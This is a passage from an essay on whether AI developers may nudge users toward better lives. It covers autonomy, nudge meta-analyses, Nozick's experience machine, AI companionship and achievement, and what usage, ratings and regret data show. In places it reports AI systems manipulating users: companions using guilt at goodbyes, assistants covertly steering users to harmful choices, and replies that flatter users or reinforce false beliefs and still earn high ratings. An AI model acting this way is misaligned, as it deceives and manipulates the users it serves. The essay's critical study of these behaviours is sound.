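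His conclusion still doesn't follow. A list of suggestions has to begin with something, but it doesn't have to begin with whatever the developer thinks is best for the user. The assistant could order the list by how well each item fits the request, or at random. If the need for some order justified any order, a developer would be justified in putting its advertisers first. The fact that influence is unavoidable shows only that influencing people isn't wrong in itself.

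Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, accepts that there is no nudge-free starting point but still thinks intention matters. He describes a customer committed to keeping kosher but tempted by bacon. A cafeteria owner might put the bacon below eye level to help the customer resist, or might put it there for no reason. The effect on the customer is the same. But a good explanation of why the customer didn't take the bacon has to mention the owner's plan in the first case, while the position of the dish usually isn't worth mentioning in the second.

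Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what you do, and non-alienation is living in line with your deepest commitments. The customer who passes over the hidden bacon has both but lacks a connection between them, because the customer kept to the commitment partly through the owner's help. Enoch thinks every effective nudge involves some loss of this kind, though it may be trivial, and that the loss is larger when the nudge has more influence on the choice.

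It may seem odd that a person's autonomy should depend on which causes are worth mentioning in an explanation. A more practical worry about deliberate influence is that it can adapt. If customers start bending down to reach the bacon, an owner determined to sell salad will move it again, while an owner with no plan will leave it where it is. Developers can compare several versions of a reply across millions of conversations and keep the one that changes the behaviour of the most people. Accidental influences also push people in different directions, whereas a developer with a view about the good life would push them all in the same direction. Deliberate influences could therefore be much harder to resist together than accidental ones, even if each was equally weak on its own. Koralus worries that people whose choices pass through such a system would end up with a kind of "autocomplete for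 life".

### Protecting choices and steering them

Sher's reply works better for non-coercive measures that help people make up their own minds than for those that steer them towards more valuable options, the two kinds Wall distinguishes. An institution that does nothing leaves people under their existing pressures, which may be bad for clear thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that well-designed measures could cancel some of those pressures and help people respond to the reasons for and against their options.

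If an AI companion's cliffhangers keep people talking after they meant to stop, removing the cliffhangers gives them more control. Waldron can hardly object, since the change makes it easier for users to decide on the merits whether to continue. Replacing the cliffhangers with hints that the user looks tired would be different, because it would counteract one nudge with another. Enoch thinks this falls short of full respect for autonomy, and that it would be better to expose the trick and explain how to avoid it.

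Koralus wants developers to focus on protective measures. On this view, an assistant should ask questions that help people examine their own views, as Socrates did, and not guide them towards outcomes that somebody else has chosen. This approach is attractive for big decisions, but it would be tiresome for small ones, such as what to have for dinner.

In practice the two kinds of measure overlap. A monthly record of hours spent with a companion helps the user reflect, but it also singles out those hours, since the user gets no such record of time spent watching television. A comparison with the average user would add social pressure. An assistant that recommends a climbing club and says why is also steering the user, but by giving reasons. Enoch doesn't think that informing someone threatens their autonomy, because the information feeds into their reasoning instead of bypassing it.

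Whether a measure is manipulative therefore depends on how it works as well as on its purpose. In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle starts from the idea that a manipulator leads the victim astray by adjusting three "psychological levers": belief, desire and emotion. Iago does this to Othello, who then murders Desdemona. A developer that secretly makes a companion boring to get the user to go out gives the user a false idea of what the conversations could be like. A perfectionist might answer that nobody is led astray by being led to a better life, but the user has still been misled about the companion, even if going out really is the better choice.

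Kniess, in *Shaping people's preferences*, argues that governments may sometimes shape what people want. His example is tobacco control, which often tries to make people want a healthy life as well as helping those who already do. *Libertarian paternalism and the problem of preference architecture* would allow governments to shape preferences for goods that any rational and reasonable person desires, so long as citizens settle the priorities among those goods in free and open deliberation. An AI developer could limit itself to such goods, but it would find the deliberation much harder to provide because its users have no assembly in which to argue about priorities.

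### How well do nudges work?

If nudges have little effect, they threaten autonomy less, but they also do less good. The best-known estimate comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), which combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (later papers give the figure as 0.43), which is small to medium by the usual conventions. Changing the structure of a choice, such as its default, worked better than changing how the options were described.

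Journals prefer positive results, so the published studies probably make nudges look more effective than they are. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many disappointing results are missing. The average effect size fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that only provide information, they found strong evidence that the average effect is zero. For structural nudges, such as defaults, their estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, so the data don't settle whether these work on average. The title therefore overstates the result for structural nudges, the kind that matters most to developers. Effects also varied a good deal, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

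Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that neither average means much because the studies are too different to combine. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also questions whether one number can summarize hundreds of studies with different methods, outcomes and populations. A developer that wants to know how its own default affects users will have to test it.

Nudges also tend to have smaller effects outside academic journals. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, trials by two government nudge units changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in published academic studies. Even 1.4 points would be a lot of people for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. But the review suggests that nudges may work better on choices people make once, such as joining a pension plan, than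 on behaviour they have to repeat. Keeping up a friendship takes repeated effort, so nudges may be less effective there.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* also reports evidence that the effect of a nudge depends on whether people already wanted the option. If so, a suggestion to see friends would mostly move users who had already been meaning to see them, and would do little for the user who is content with an AI companion. This is reassuring about autonomy, but it is a problem for perfectionists. Nudges would be least effective where only a perfectionist has a reason to use them, since a neutralist could also support helping people do what they already want.

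The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, developers would have to choose between honesty and results. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* by combining 117 comparisons from 23 publications. Telling people about a nudge didn't weaken it, and the open nudges did better on measures of behaviour. However, 88% of the comparisons involved defaults, and only two of the publications reported field experiments. In the studies that also had a group without any nudge, openness made no significant difference.

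This removes the main excuse for secrecy, at least for defaults. But it also suggests that disclosure protects people less than one might hope. If people had used the message to discount the default, the default should have had less effect. Perhaps they agreed with it, or took the message as a recommendation. Either way, a developer can't assume that telling users about an influence frees them from it.

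### Answer style, order and suggestions

A default answer style can make a large difference to what people learn. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand students practising maths at a Turkish high school. Some could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a tutor based on the same model that withheld answers and gave hints teachers had helped to design, and the rest had only their books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with books and notes alone. But in a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with only books and notes, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

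The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't measurably improve exam scores. The chatbot group also didn't realise that they had learned less, which is a reason to tell students about the risk as well as changing the default. This early experiment used a model that is now very old. In another experiment from the same period, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. That result is more encouraging about tutors, but it doesn't show what the hints contributed, because the tutor was compared with a class and not with a chatbot that gave answers.

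A developer can offer both experiments as good evidence to students who care about learning. But they don't show how a default would affect students who could switch it off, or that a student who prefers playing in a band ought to want the learning. The default becomes manipulative if the assistant pretends that it can't write the essay, hides how to ask for one, or goes back to giving hints every time the student opens a new chat.

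The order of a list is a milder influence because the user can see every option. If someone asks for ideas for a free evening and the assistant puts a choir above a video game, they can read on. The order becomes deceptive when the assistant implies that it ranked the ideas by how well they suit the user, but actually ranked them by how worthwhile the developer thinks they are. Leaving out the game is worse than putting it last because the user can't question an omission they don't know about.

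Suggestions can affect people more than they realise. In experiments with about 2,600 participants, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences. When the completions favoured one side, the writers' own attitudes moved towards it. Most writers didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made no real difference. The experiments measured opinions about public issues, not decisions about how to live, but an assistant that completes a user's message to a friend could influence the user's plans in much the same way.

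Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an assistant that was either neutral or secretly promoting harmful options. In the financial decisions, 62% of people moved towards the harmful options with the manipulative assistant, compared with 36% with the neutral one. The figures for emotional decisions were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative assistant a set of psychological tactics hardly changed the results, so a hidden aim seems to be enough to sway people. A perfectionist developer would be promoting better options, but users can't tell a benevolent hidden aim from a harmful one. An assistant that brings up the climbing club should therefore be ready to explain why.

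### Tone, friction and memory

Tone is harder to judge because every reply has one. Enoch imagines an employer who gives staff good reasons to save for retirement, but in a deep voice because people trust deep voices. The employer is partly persuading and partly nudging them. Enoch thinks human life would be hard to imagine without such influences, and a friendly assistant is no worse than a teacher who makes jokes to keep the class listening.

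Tone is harder to defend when it pressures people in ways unrelated to the reasons for a choice. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that when people said goodbye to companions on six popular apps, more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A developer could use guilt for better ends, for instance by having the assistant sound disappointed when a student asks for a finished essay. The student might then write the essay, but the disappointment wouldn't give them a reason to.

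Friction means extra steps or delays. Asking a student what they want to argue takes a few seconds, but the answer improves the essay. A thirty-second wait before the essay appears only makes some students give up. This kind of friction penalizes busy or impatient people most, whatever their reasons. The developer also can't conclude from the number of people who give up that they agreed with it. If most people keep a default, they may like it, or they may not have found the setting.

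Memory lets an assistant time its suggestions. Enoch gives the example of someone who knows their partner gives way more easily after a good meal, and so waits until after dinner to bring up the holiday they want. An assistant with a year of conversations might learn that a user is most suggestible late at night or just after a quarrel, and mention the climbing club then, exploiting what the user had confided. The same memory could help the user if the assistant reminded them of a plan they had made themselves, at a time they had picked. An assistant also manipulates a user when it recalls selectively, for example by bringing up only the evenings they regretted. Users can't check for this unless they can see, correct and delete what the assistant has stored.

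### Conditions for promoting the good openly

Enoch thinks a nudge is wrong when the relationship includes a duty not to influence the other person in that way. You owe your partner more than a cafeteria owes its customers, though you may still smile when you suggest a holiday. An assistant that knows about a user's health, work and family is more like a personal adviser than a cafeteria, and people expect advisers to be open about what they are trying to achieve. Its developer should therefore accept stricter limits on nudging than a cafeteria would.

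The user should be able to find out what the assistant is encouraging and why when it happens, not only from a policy document. If the user asks why the assistant made a suggestion, it should answer truthfully. If the developer would be embarrassed to have the assistant explain a default, framing or suggestion, the assistant probably shouldn't use it.

Because disclosure may not weaken an influence, users also need an easy way to stop it. One request should be enough, and its effect should last. Users should still be able to get a finished essay, a video game or a long evening with an AI companion without a penalty or a pointless wait.

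An assistant should influence people by giving them something to think about. Asking about a friend meets this standard if the question would make as much sense at any hour, but not if the developer has timed it for when the user feels lonely. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't test wordings of a suggestion to go out until it finds the one that most people follow. It could instead ask people some weeks later, including those who ignored the suggestion, whether they were glad the assistant had made it.

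A developer could meet these conditions and still misjudge what is good for people. If its assistant discouraged video games in favour of novels, the advice would be wrong even if the assistant was open about it and let anyone switch the advice off. But the developer would have a good answer to Waldron, because its users would know what it was trying to do, could weigh its reasons, and could tell it to stop.

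## Are simulated companionship and effortless achievement worth less than they feel?

A developer that encourages the companion user to see friends, or the student to write their own essays, assumes that an evening with a chatbot, or an essay written by one, can be worth less than it feels. Hedonists deny this because they think only pleasant experience is good in itself.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) argues that hedonists are wrong. He imagines a machine that could make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose your experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they were real. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick expects most readers to refuse.

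1. If only the way a life feels from the inside affected how good it is for the person living it, a life in the machine would be at least as good as any life outside.
2. A life in the machine would not be at least as good as any life outside.
3. Therefore, something other than the way a life feels affects how good it is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hedonists have to accept the first premise because the machine could supply any experience they like. They therefore have to deny the second, which Nozick supports by appealing to people's reluctance to plug in. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, this reluctance can't prove the premise, because most people might value something that has no value. It is better to treat the reluctance as evidence, since perhaps the best explanation for it is that contact with reality matters. A better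 explanation of the reluctance would undermine the argument.

Nozick suggests that we want to do things, not just experience doing them, that we want to be a certain sort of person, and that we want contact with a world deeper than anything people have made. He also imagines a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result you would have produced yourself. He finds it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us.

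If the experience machine argument works, it refutes hedonism and any other theory on which only mental states matter. It doesn't refute desire theories, because people who want real friends don't get them in the machine. Nozick went further in 1989, writing that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it". That is a perfectionist claim about value, and the thought experiment alone doesn't establish it. The thought experiment also doesn't show how much reality matters compared with pleasure.

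### Would people really refuse?

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports that 66 of 79 first-year students refused to plug in when given Nozick's story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused were ignoring the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. When Guido Löhr tested several versions of the story, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made similar mistakes, compared with 39% of other people.

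A more serious problem is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things merely because they are already that way. Nozick's readers believe they already live in the real world, so refusing to plug in also lets them keep the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tried to separate the two motives by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that their whole life so far had been a computer program and that they could now unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 50% when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and only 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison.

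These figures suggest that many people who refuse Nozick's offer are more attached to their present life than to reality. But as Weijers (2018) notes in *Experience Machine Experiments*, De Brigard tested only 24 students on each version, so the first two results differ by a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13%, which makes the experiment look more damaging to Nozick than it is, because someone could value reality a great deal and still not go to prison for it. The reversed story also has its own bias, because the machine is now the status quo.

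Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of about 80 students, 54.5% recommended the machine. With a sample of that size, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but it is far above the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers attributes 16 points of the gap to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to deciding for a stranger, and 12 to evening out the status quo.

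When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of participants who would choose it rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive, so it mainly tests whether they mind having feelings that don't fit their situation, rather than whether they value contact with reality. About half of the participants apparently don't mind.

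### What survives the bias

In Weijers's story, the machine offers Boris far more pleasure than reality does, so a student could recommend the machine and still believe that reality has some value, just not enough to outweigh the lost pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them recommended reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

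The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters would recommend it in case reality matters too. The result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but possibly very little. Weijers's own experiment suggests that some people give it more, since nearly half of his students thought Boris should give up a vastly more enjoyable life for a real one.

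A later experiment by Weijers is more relevant to AI companions. He asked 140 people in the United States whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered separate machines and were out of reach. In that group, 68% said yes, although they would meet only simulated versions of the people they had lost. People therefore seem to value reality in large part for the other people in it. The result supports the worry that someone who spends every evening with a chatbot is missing something, but it also suggests that most people would rather have simulated company than none.

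### How a companion differs from the machine

The companion user knows that the character is software, goes to work in the morning and can close the app at any time, none of which is possible for someone in the tank. Nozick didn't object to using his machine for a while, since it might teach you something or give you pleasures that would be "quite acceptable in limited doses". Three hours an evening is a large dose, but it is much less than the lifetime in the machine that he objected to.

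The user also does real things during those hours, such as putting the day's worries into words and thinking about the replies. If nobody cares about the user, the companion resembles the machine mainly in making the user feel cared about. In this respect it is more like Hindriks and Douven's pill, because it can produce the feeling without changing what the user believes about the world.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. But people in Second Life meet other people, so their experience suggests that friendship doesn't require physical surroundings, while leaving open whether it requires another person.

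Critics of AI companions make three complaints that are easy to confuse: users believe something false, nobody cares about them in return, and chatbots replace human relationships. A user can have any one of these problems without the others. Somebody with plenty of friends may wrongly believe that a chatbot loves them, and a housebound widower who understands exactly what a chatbot is may have no friendships for it to replace.

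### False belief

Nozick's later version of the argument includes a man who is happy because he is deceived. His friends and the critics only pretend to admire his art, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few people would want this life for their own children, however pleasant it felt. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot misses them during the day is in a similar position.

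This complaint doesn't apply to users who know they are talking to a machine. Research that Sahandi and Banks review suggests that people can respond to a machine's actual social abilities, such as taking turns in conversation, without attributing human consciousness to it. But Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, observes that people can constantly experience a chatbot as caring about them while judging that it doesn't. If so, the reminders that New York requires could correct a user's beliefs without changing how the relationship feels.

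An experience of this kind isn't necessarily bad. People cry at films without believing anyone has died. It becomes a problem when it leads people to act as if the fiction were true, for example by staying up late because they would feel guilty leaving the character alone.

### Care that goes only one way

Helton (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* that two parties are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's own sake and is disposed to act on that care. Helton thinks current language models can't meet this condition because they lack consciousness, emotions and deep values. Helton thinks users can't meet it either, because caring for something for its own sake requires serving interests that belong to it, and a language model's interests, like a car's, depend on what people want from it.

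Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, make a similar argument by comparing a car with a camel. Both can be in good or bad condition, but a car's good condition depends on what people use cars for, while a camel would have a good of its own even if nobody rode it. They expect the reply that users love the character and not the software, and respond by imagining Lamentbot, a chatbot that portrays a miserable person so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the character would be better off but the product would be broken. They conclude that the character, like the software, is a tool.

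Something can be made for a purpose and still have a good of its own, so this argument is too quick. People breed sheepdogs to herd, yet a sheepdog's life can go well or badly for the dog. Lott and Hasselberger can answer that dogs are living things, but they leave open whether only living things have a good of their own. Their conclusion may well be true of today's chatbots, but it depends on an unsettled theory about which things have interests. That makes it a poor basis for a policy that people with different outlooks are supposed to accept.

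Future systems might meet Helton's condition, but Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, thinks an AI that could really care about its user would be in the position of a slave. Klingsheim doubts that a slave and a master can be good friends.

Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, defend a much less demanding account of friendship. They define friendship as a relationship in which the parties have positive intentions towards each other and a clear majority of their interactions are rewarding. Feelings aren't necessary, since people with depersonalisation disorder may feel nothing for their friends and still treat them well. If developers program an AI to aim at its user's well-being, Munn and Weijers think it has the positive intentions friendship needs.

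Their example shows that a friend can lack feelings, but someone with depersonalisation disorder still has a life of their own and gives up part of it to be with you. Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* treats this as the main difference between a friend and a chatbot. It argues that a person who spends an evening with you can't spend it elsewhere, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing, so its attention means nothing. The argument is right about the pleasure of being chosen, but it exaggerates when it dismisses the attention entirely, because a radio presenter gives up nothing extra for each listener and still keeps people company at night.

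Other defenders give up the claim that care is mutual. Lott and Hasselberger discuss the roboticist Kate Darling, who compares robots to pets and expects people to form a new kind of relationship with them, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who uses "e-friendship" for one-way affection. On these views, a chatbot can be good company without being a friend in the usual sense. Arnet (2025), a critic of AI companions, also grants that they can offer a steady hand or a kind word, though not the mutual care of the truest friendships.

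Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "friend", but there is also the question of whether a relationship without mutual care is bad or only lacks one of the best things about friendship. Helton argues that it can be bad in itself. A person who tries to be friends with a chatbot is using one of the most valuable human capacities in an attempt that is bound to fail, like someone who studies a pseudo-science to gain knowledge. Helton accepts that comfort or relief from loneliness may still make the relationship worthwhile overall.

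A commenter on Helton's post replied that blocking a capacity isn't always bad. An artist who ties their own legs together for a performance can't walk, but nothing has gone wrong. Similarly, a lonely person who knows that a chatbot can't be their friend may want only relief from loneliness, and may get it. That seems right, and Helton already exempts people who use a chatbot to relieve boredom or practise social skills. Helton's argument therefore applies only to users who are looking for mutual care, and a developer can't easily identify them from the length or warmth of their conversations.

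Munn and Weijers's definition also excludes the con artist who befriends somebody to exploit them, however pleasant the conversations are. A companion trained mainly to keep people subscribed might fail to qualify for the same reason. Critics and defenders of AI friendship can therefore agree that a developer should train a companion to serve its user's interests.

### Displacement

Whether an AI companion displaces human relationships depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. If three hours with a chatbot replace television, the user loses no friendships, but if they replace evenings with old friends, the loss is serious. It would be just as serious if the chatbot really cared about the user, since a new romantic partner can displace friends too.

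Munn and Weijers accept this concern. They value friendships with AI to the extent that these are rewarding and don't replace or discourage more valuable relationships. The housebound person in their example has few other ways to make friends, and so may gain from an AI companion while losing almost nothing.

Some critics fear that chatbots could gradually displace human friendship. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, featured in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, thinks that a chatbot that never causes you grief, and that you can turn off at will, doesn't prepare you for friendship with people. Lott and Hasselberger add that close friendships demand patience, forgiveness and self-sacrifice, and can strengthen these virtues over time. These predictions are plausible, but researchers would have to follow users to test them, just as they have to measure whether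 companions make people more or less lonely.

### What makes something an achievement

The student's essays resemble the output of Nozick's result machine. The essays exist, but the student didn't write them. The philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement helps to explain what may be missing. As Bradford (2016) summarises it in *Featured Philosop-her*, an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product.

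Bradford defines difficulty in terms of effort and requires competence for achievement, which rules out luck. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) explains that winning the lottery is extremely hard, but a winner hasn't achieved anything because buying the ticket took no skill. Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car* gives a similar example of a student who guesses the right answer in a test. According to Bradford, people who achieve something know what they are doing and understand the final product in the right way.

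Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that the value of the product can't fully explain why achievements are valuable. A finished crossword is useless, but solving a hard one may still be worth doing. Bradford's explanation is perfectionist: difficult tasks exercise the will, competent work exercises rationality, and both are characteristic human capacities. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that, on this account, exercising both capacities together is worth more than exercising them separately. Someone who holds a plank for five minutes and then solves an easy puzzle has used both, but not in a single achievement.

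Bradford's emphasis on effort has some odd results. If two students write equally good essays, but one finds it harder because of a broken keyboard, the extra effort hardly seems to make that essay a greater achievement. A gifted composer may also write a fine song with little effort. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that the will is only one of several capacities that matter, and that an activity is an achievement if it fully exercises any of them. On this account, the song can be an achievement because it makes full use of the composer's musical imagination.

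### Essays, code and games

If a student asks an AI assistant for an essay and submits it, the essay is not the student's achievement on either account, because requesting it took hardly any effort or skill and the student may not understand it. But the student probably doesn't feel proud of it, and may achieve as much with a band in a year as a classmate who writes every assignment.

With code, people often want only the product. Someone who asks an assistant for a script to rename 2,000 holiday photos hasn't achieved anything, but they lose almost nothing because achievement wasn't their aim. A clinic's booking system is also just as useful to patients if nobody struggled to build it.

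Games are different because finishing one usually has little value apart from playing it. If an AI solves a hard puzzle for a player, they get the victory screen but miss what made the puzzle worth attempting. Another player may care only about the story and use the AI to get past a fight they find tedious, which is no worse than skipping a dull chapter of a novel. An assistant can't tell these two players apart from the game alone, but it could offer a hint before the full solution.

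### When is directing an AI an achievement?

Suppose a nurse spends two months directing AI agents to build a staff rota program for a hospital ward. She writes no code, but she decides what the program has to do, rejects two designs, and notices that it gives people a night shift directly before a day shift. On Bradford's account this can be an achievement, because the work is difficult and succeeds largely through her knowledge of the ward. She has achieved a working rota system but not a feat of programming, much as a film director can achieve a great film without operating the camera.

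Suppose someone else keeps asking for new versions of a program until one happens to pass its tests. This may take many tedious hours, but it resembles buying a lot of lottery tickets. The person can't explain why the final version works and would have accepted a worse one if it had passed.

Bradford and the critics of the effort requirement would disagree about easier cases. An experienced editor might need only ten minutes to get an excellent short story from an assistant, because she sees at once what is wrong with each draft. Bradford would probably say this was too easy to be much of an achievement. On the broader account, it could be an achievement if it made full use of her literary judgment.

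To judge what a nurse has achieved by designing a rota with an AI assistant, it helps to ask how much worse the rota would have been with a less able person in charge. The answer may change as assistants improve. If next year's assistant can design the rota from a single request, making that request will take no particular skill, although the nurse could then attempt something harder.

People can also overestimate what they have achieved. Nozick's deceived man took pride in art that nobody admired, and an assistant that calls a user's weak poem brilliant puts the user in much the same position. So does an assistant that rewrites most of a report and then congratulates the user on their writing. In both cases the achievement feels greater than it is because the user has a false belief, which the assistant can avoid causing by giving an honest opinion and being clear about who did what.

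### Which judgments can a moderate policy use?

It is bad for most people, if not all, to be deceived about whether anyone loves them or whether their work is any good. This judgment is convincing and widely accepted, as Chan and Mang require. Rowland's experiment and Nozick's deceived man both support it, and hedonists can usually accept it too, because people tend to suffer when they discover the deception. It would justify honest criticism of a user's novel, and training a companion not to claim that it misses the user unless the developer has good grounds to think it does.

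Even Munn and Weijers would regret losing a more valuable relationship to a chatbot, which strengthens the case that close relationships are good for most people. The claim that doing difficult things well is valuable is nearly as well supported, despite the dispute about effort, but we can't infer from it which difficult things a particular person should do.

Helton's claim that some relationships with chatbots are bad in themselves rests on a serious argument, not just on taste. But the argument is too controversial for a moderate policy, and it doesn't apply to everyone who enjoys a companion. The experiments also don't support a general rule that real experiences are better than more pleasant simulated ones, since people divide almost evenly over Boris.

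Other judgments have much weaker support. The claim that people who direct AI agents aren't doing real work, for example, mostly reflects a preference for familiar kinds of effort. A developer may also find romance with a chatbot embarrassing. Even if the user isn't deceived or neglecting anyone, the developer can still say that the relationship lacks mutual care. That is a good reason not to advertise the chatbot as a replacement for a human partner, but it doesn't show that the user should spend their time differently.

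## What can usage, regret and well-being data show about what is good for users?

A developer that doesn't trust its own opinion of the companion user's evenings could turn to data. It knows how long the user talks and may know how they rate the conversations. It could also ask them months later whether they regret the time they spent, or give them a questionnaire about how their life is going. These methods measure different things, and an evening can score well on one and badly on another.

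### Time spent

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. If someone spends three free hours talking to a chatbot when they could have done almost anything else, the simplest explanation is that they wanted to. But two experiments on phones and social media suggest that people can use a product heavily and still wish they used it less.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut down for a few weeks. These people still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others got an optional tool for limiting their own app use, which reduced use of the apps by about 16% even though there was no reward for using it. People who always did what they planned would have no reason to set such limits. Using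 a model based on these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A record of someone's hours can't show which hours those problems caused.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a different problem in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023): many American college students kept TikTok and Instagram accounts because other students had them, and would have preferred that nobody did. The researchers asked students how much money they would need to give up their accounts for four weeks, and made some of the offers real. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have other students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 to have them do the same on Instagram.

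Students may be in a similar trap with essays. If most of a class hands in polished work written with an assistant, a student who writes alone may get lower marks. Each student therefore has a reason to use the assistant, even if all of them would prefer a course where nobody did. The companion user is less likely to be trapped this way, because they don't fall behind anyone by going out.

Time can also understate a benefit. An assistant that repairs a spreadsheet in one minute is more useful than one that needs twenty.

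In both experiments, the researchers compared what people did with what they planned or preferred. A neutralist can accept that comparison because it doesn't assume that scrolling is worthless. A developer could make a similar comparison by offering the companion user an optional time limit. If the user declines it, they probably intend to spend the three hours, though Allcott and his co-authors also found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems.

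### Ratings

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a conversation at about the time it happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at which conversations people like. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might distort a person's beliefs about reality, or in which the person handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Some users, for instance, asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them.

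Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases, they found at least one of the three problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures are approximate. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can change whether a conversation counts towards the 8%, which includes moderate cases but not mild ones.

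Sharma and colleagues also used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe problem of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. People apparently like hearing that they are right about an ex-partner and having someone else decide what they should do next. The evidence is limited because people who rate conversations may be unusual, and they did not see a less flattering reply for comparison.

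This matters because developers use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall. So the preference model didn't clearly favor disempowering replies, as users' thumbs-up ratings did, but using it to choose replies didn't make them much less disempowering either.

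### Regret

Some users told Claude that they had acted on its advice and wished they hadn't. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". Conversations that already showed signs of such regret got far fewer thumbs-up than average. The study doesn't show that users changed their minds about a conversation, because nobody asked them to rate the same one twice.

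People who had adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement gave their conversations above-average ratings. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the false beliefs. People have to discover a mistake before they can regret it, so regret is a poor way to detect deception. Sharma and colleagues also treat their counts as minimums, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

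People can also regret things that were good for them. A person whose family makes fun of chatbots may come to regret evenings that did them good. Whether people report regret also depends on when they are asked. At seven in the morning after a late night, the companion user may regret the last hour of conversation, but by noon they may look forward to the next one. People usually regret a choice by comparing it with an alternative they can picture, so someone who has never been climbing is unlikely to regret the years they didn't climb.

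A developer that asked only current users about regret would miss people who had stopped using the companion because they regretted it. It would do better to survey a random sample of everyone who used the companion six months earlier and ask what they would rather have done.

### Experiments on loneliness

Well-being scales consist of questions about a person's life rather than about a product. To find out how a chatbot affects the answers, researchers randomly assign people to groups, so that the groups differ only by chance before the experiment begins.

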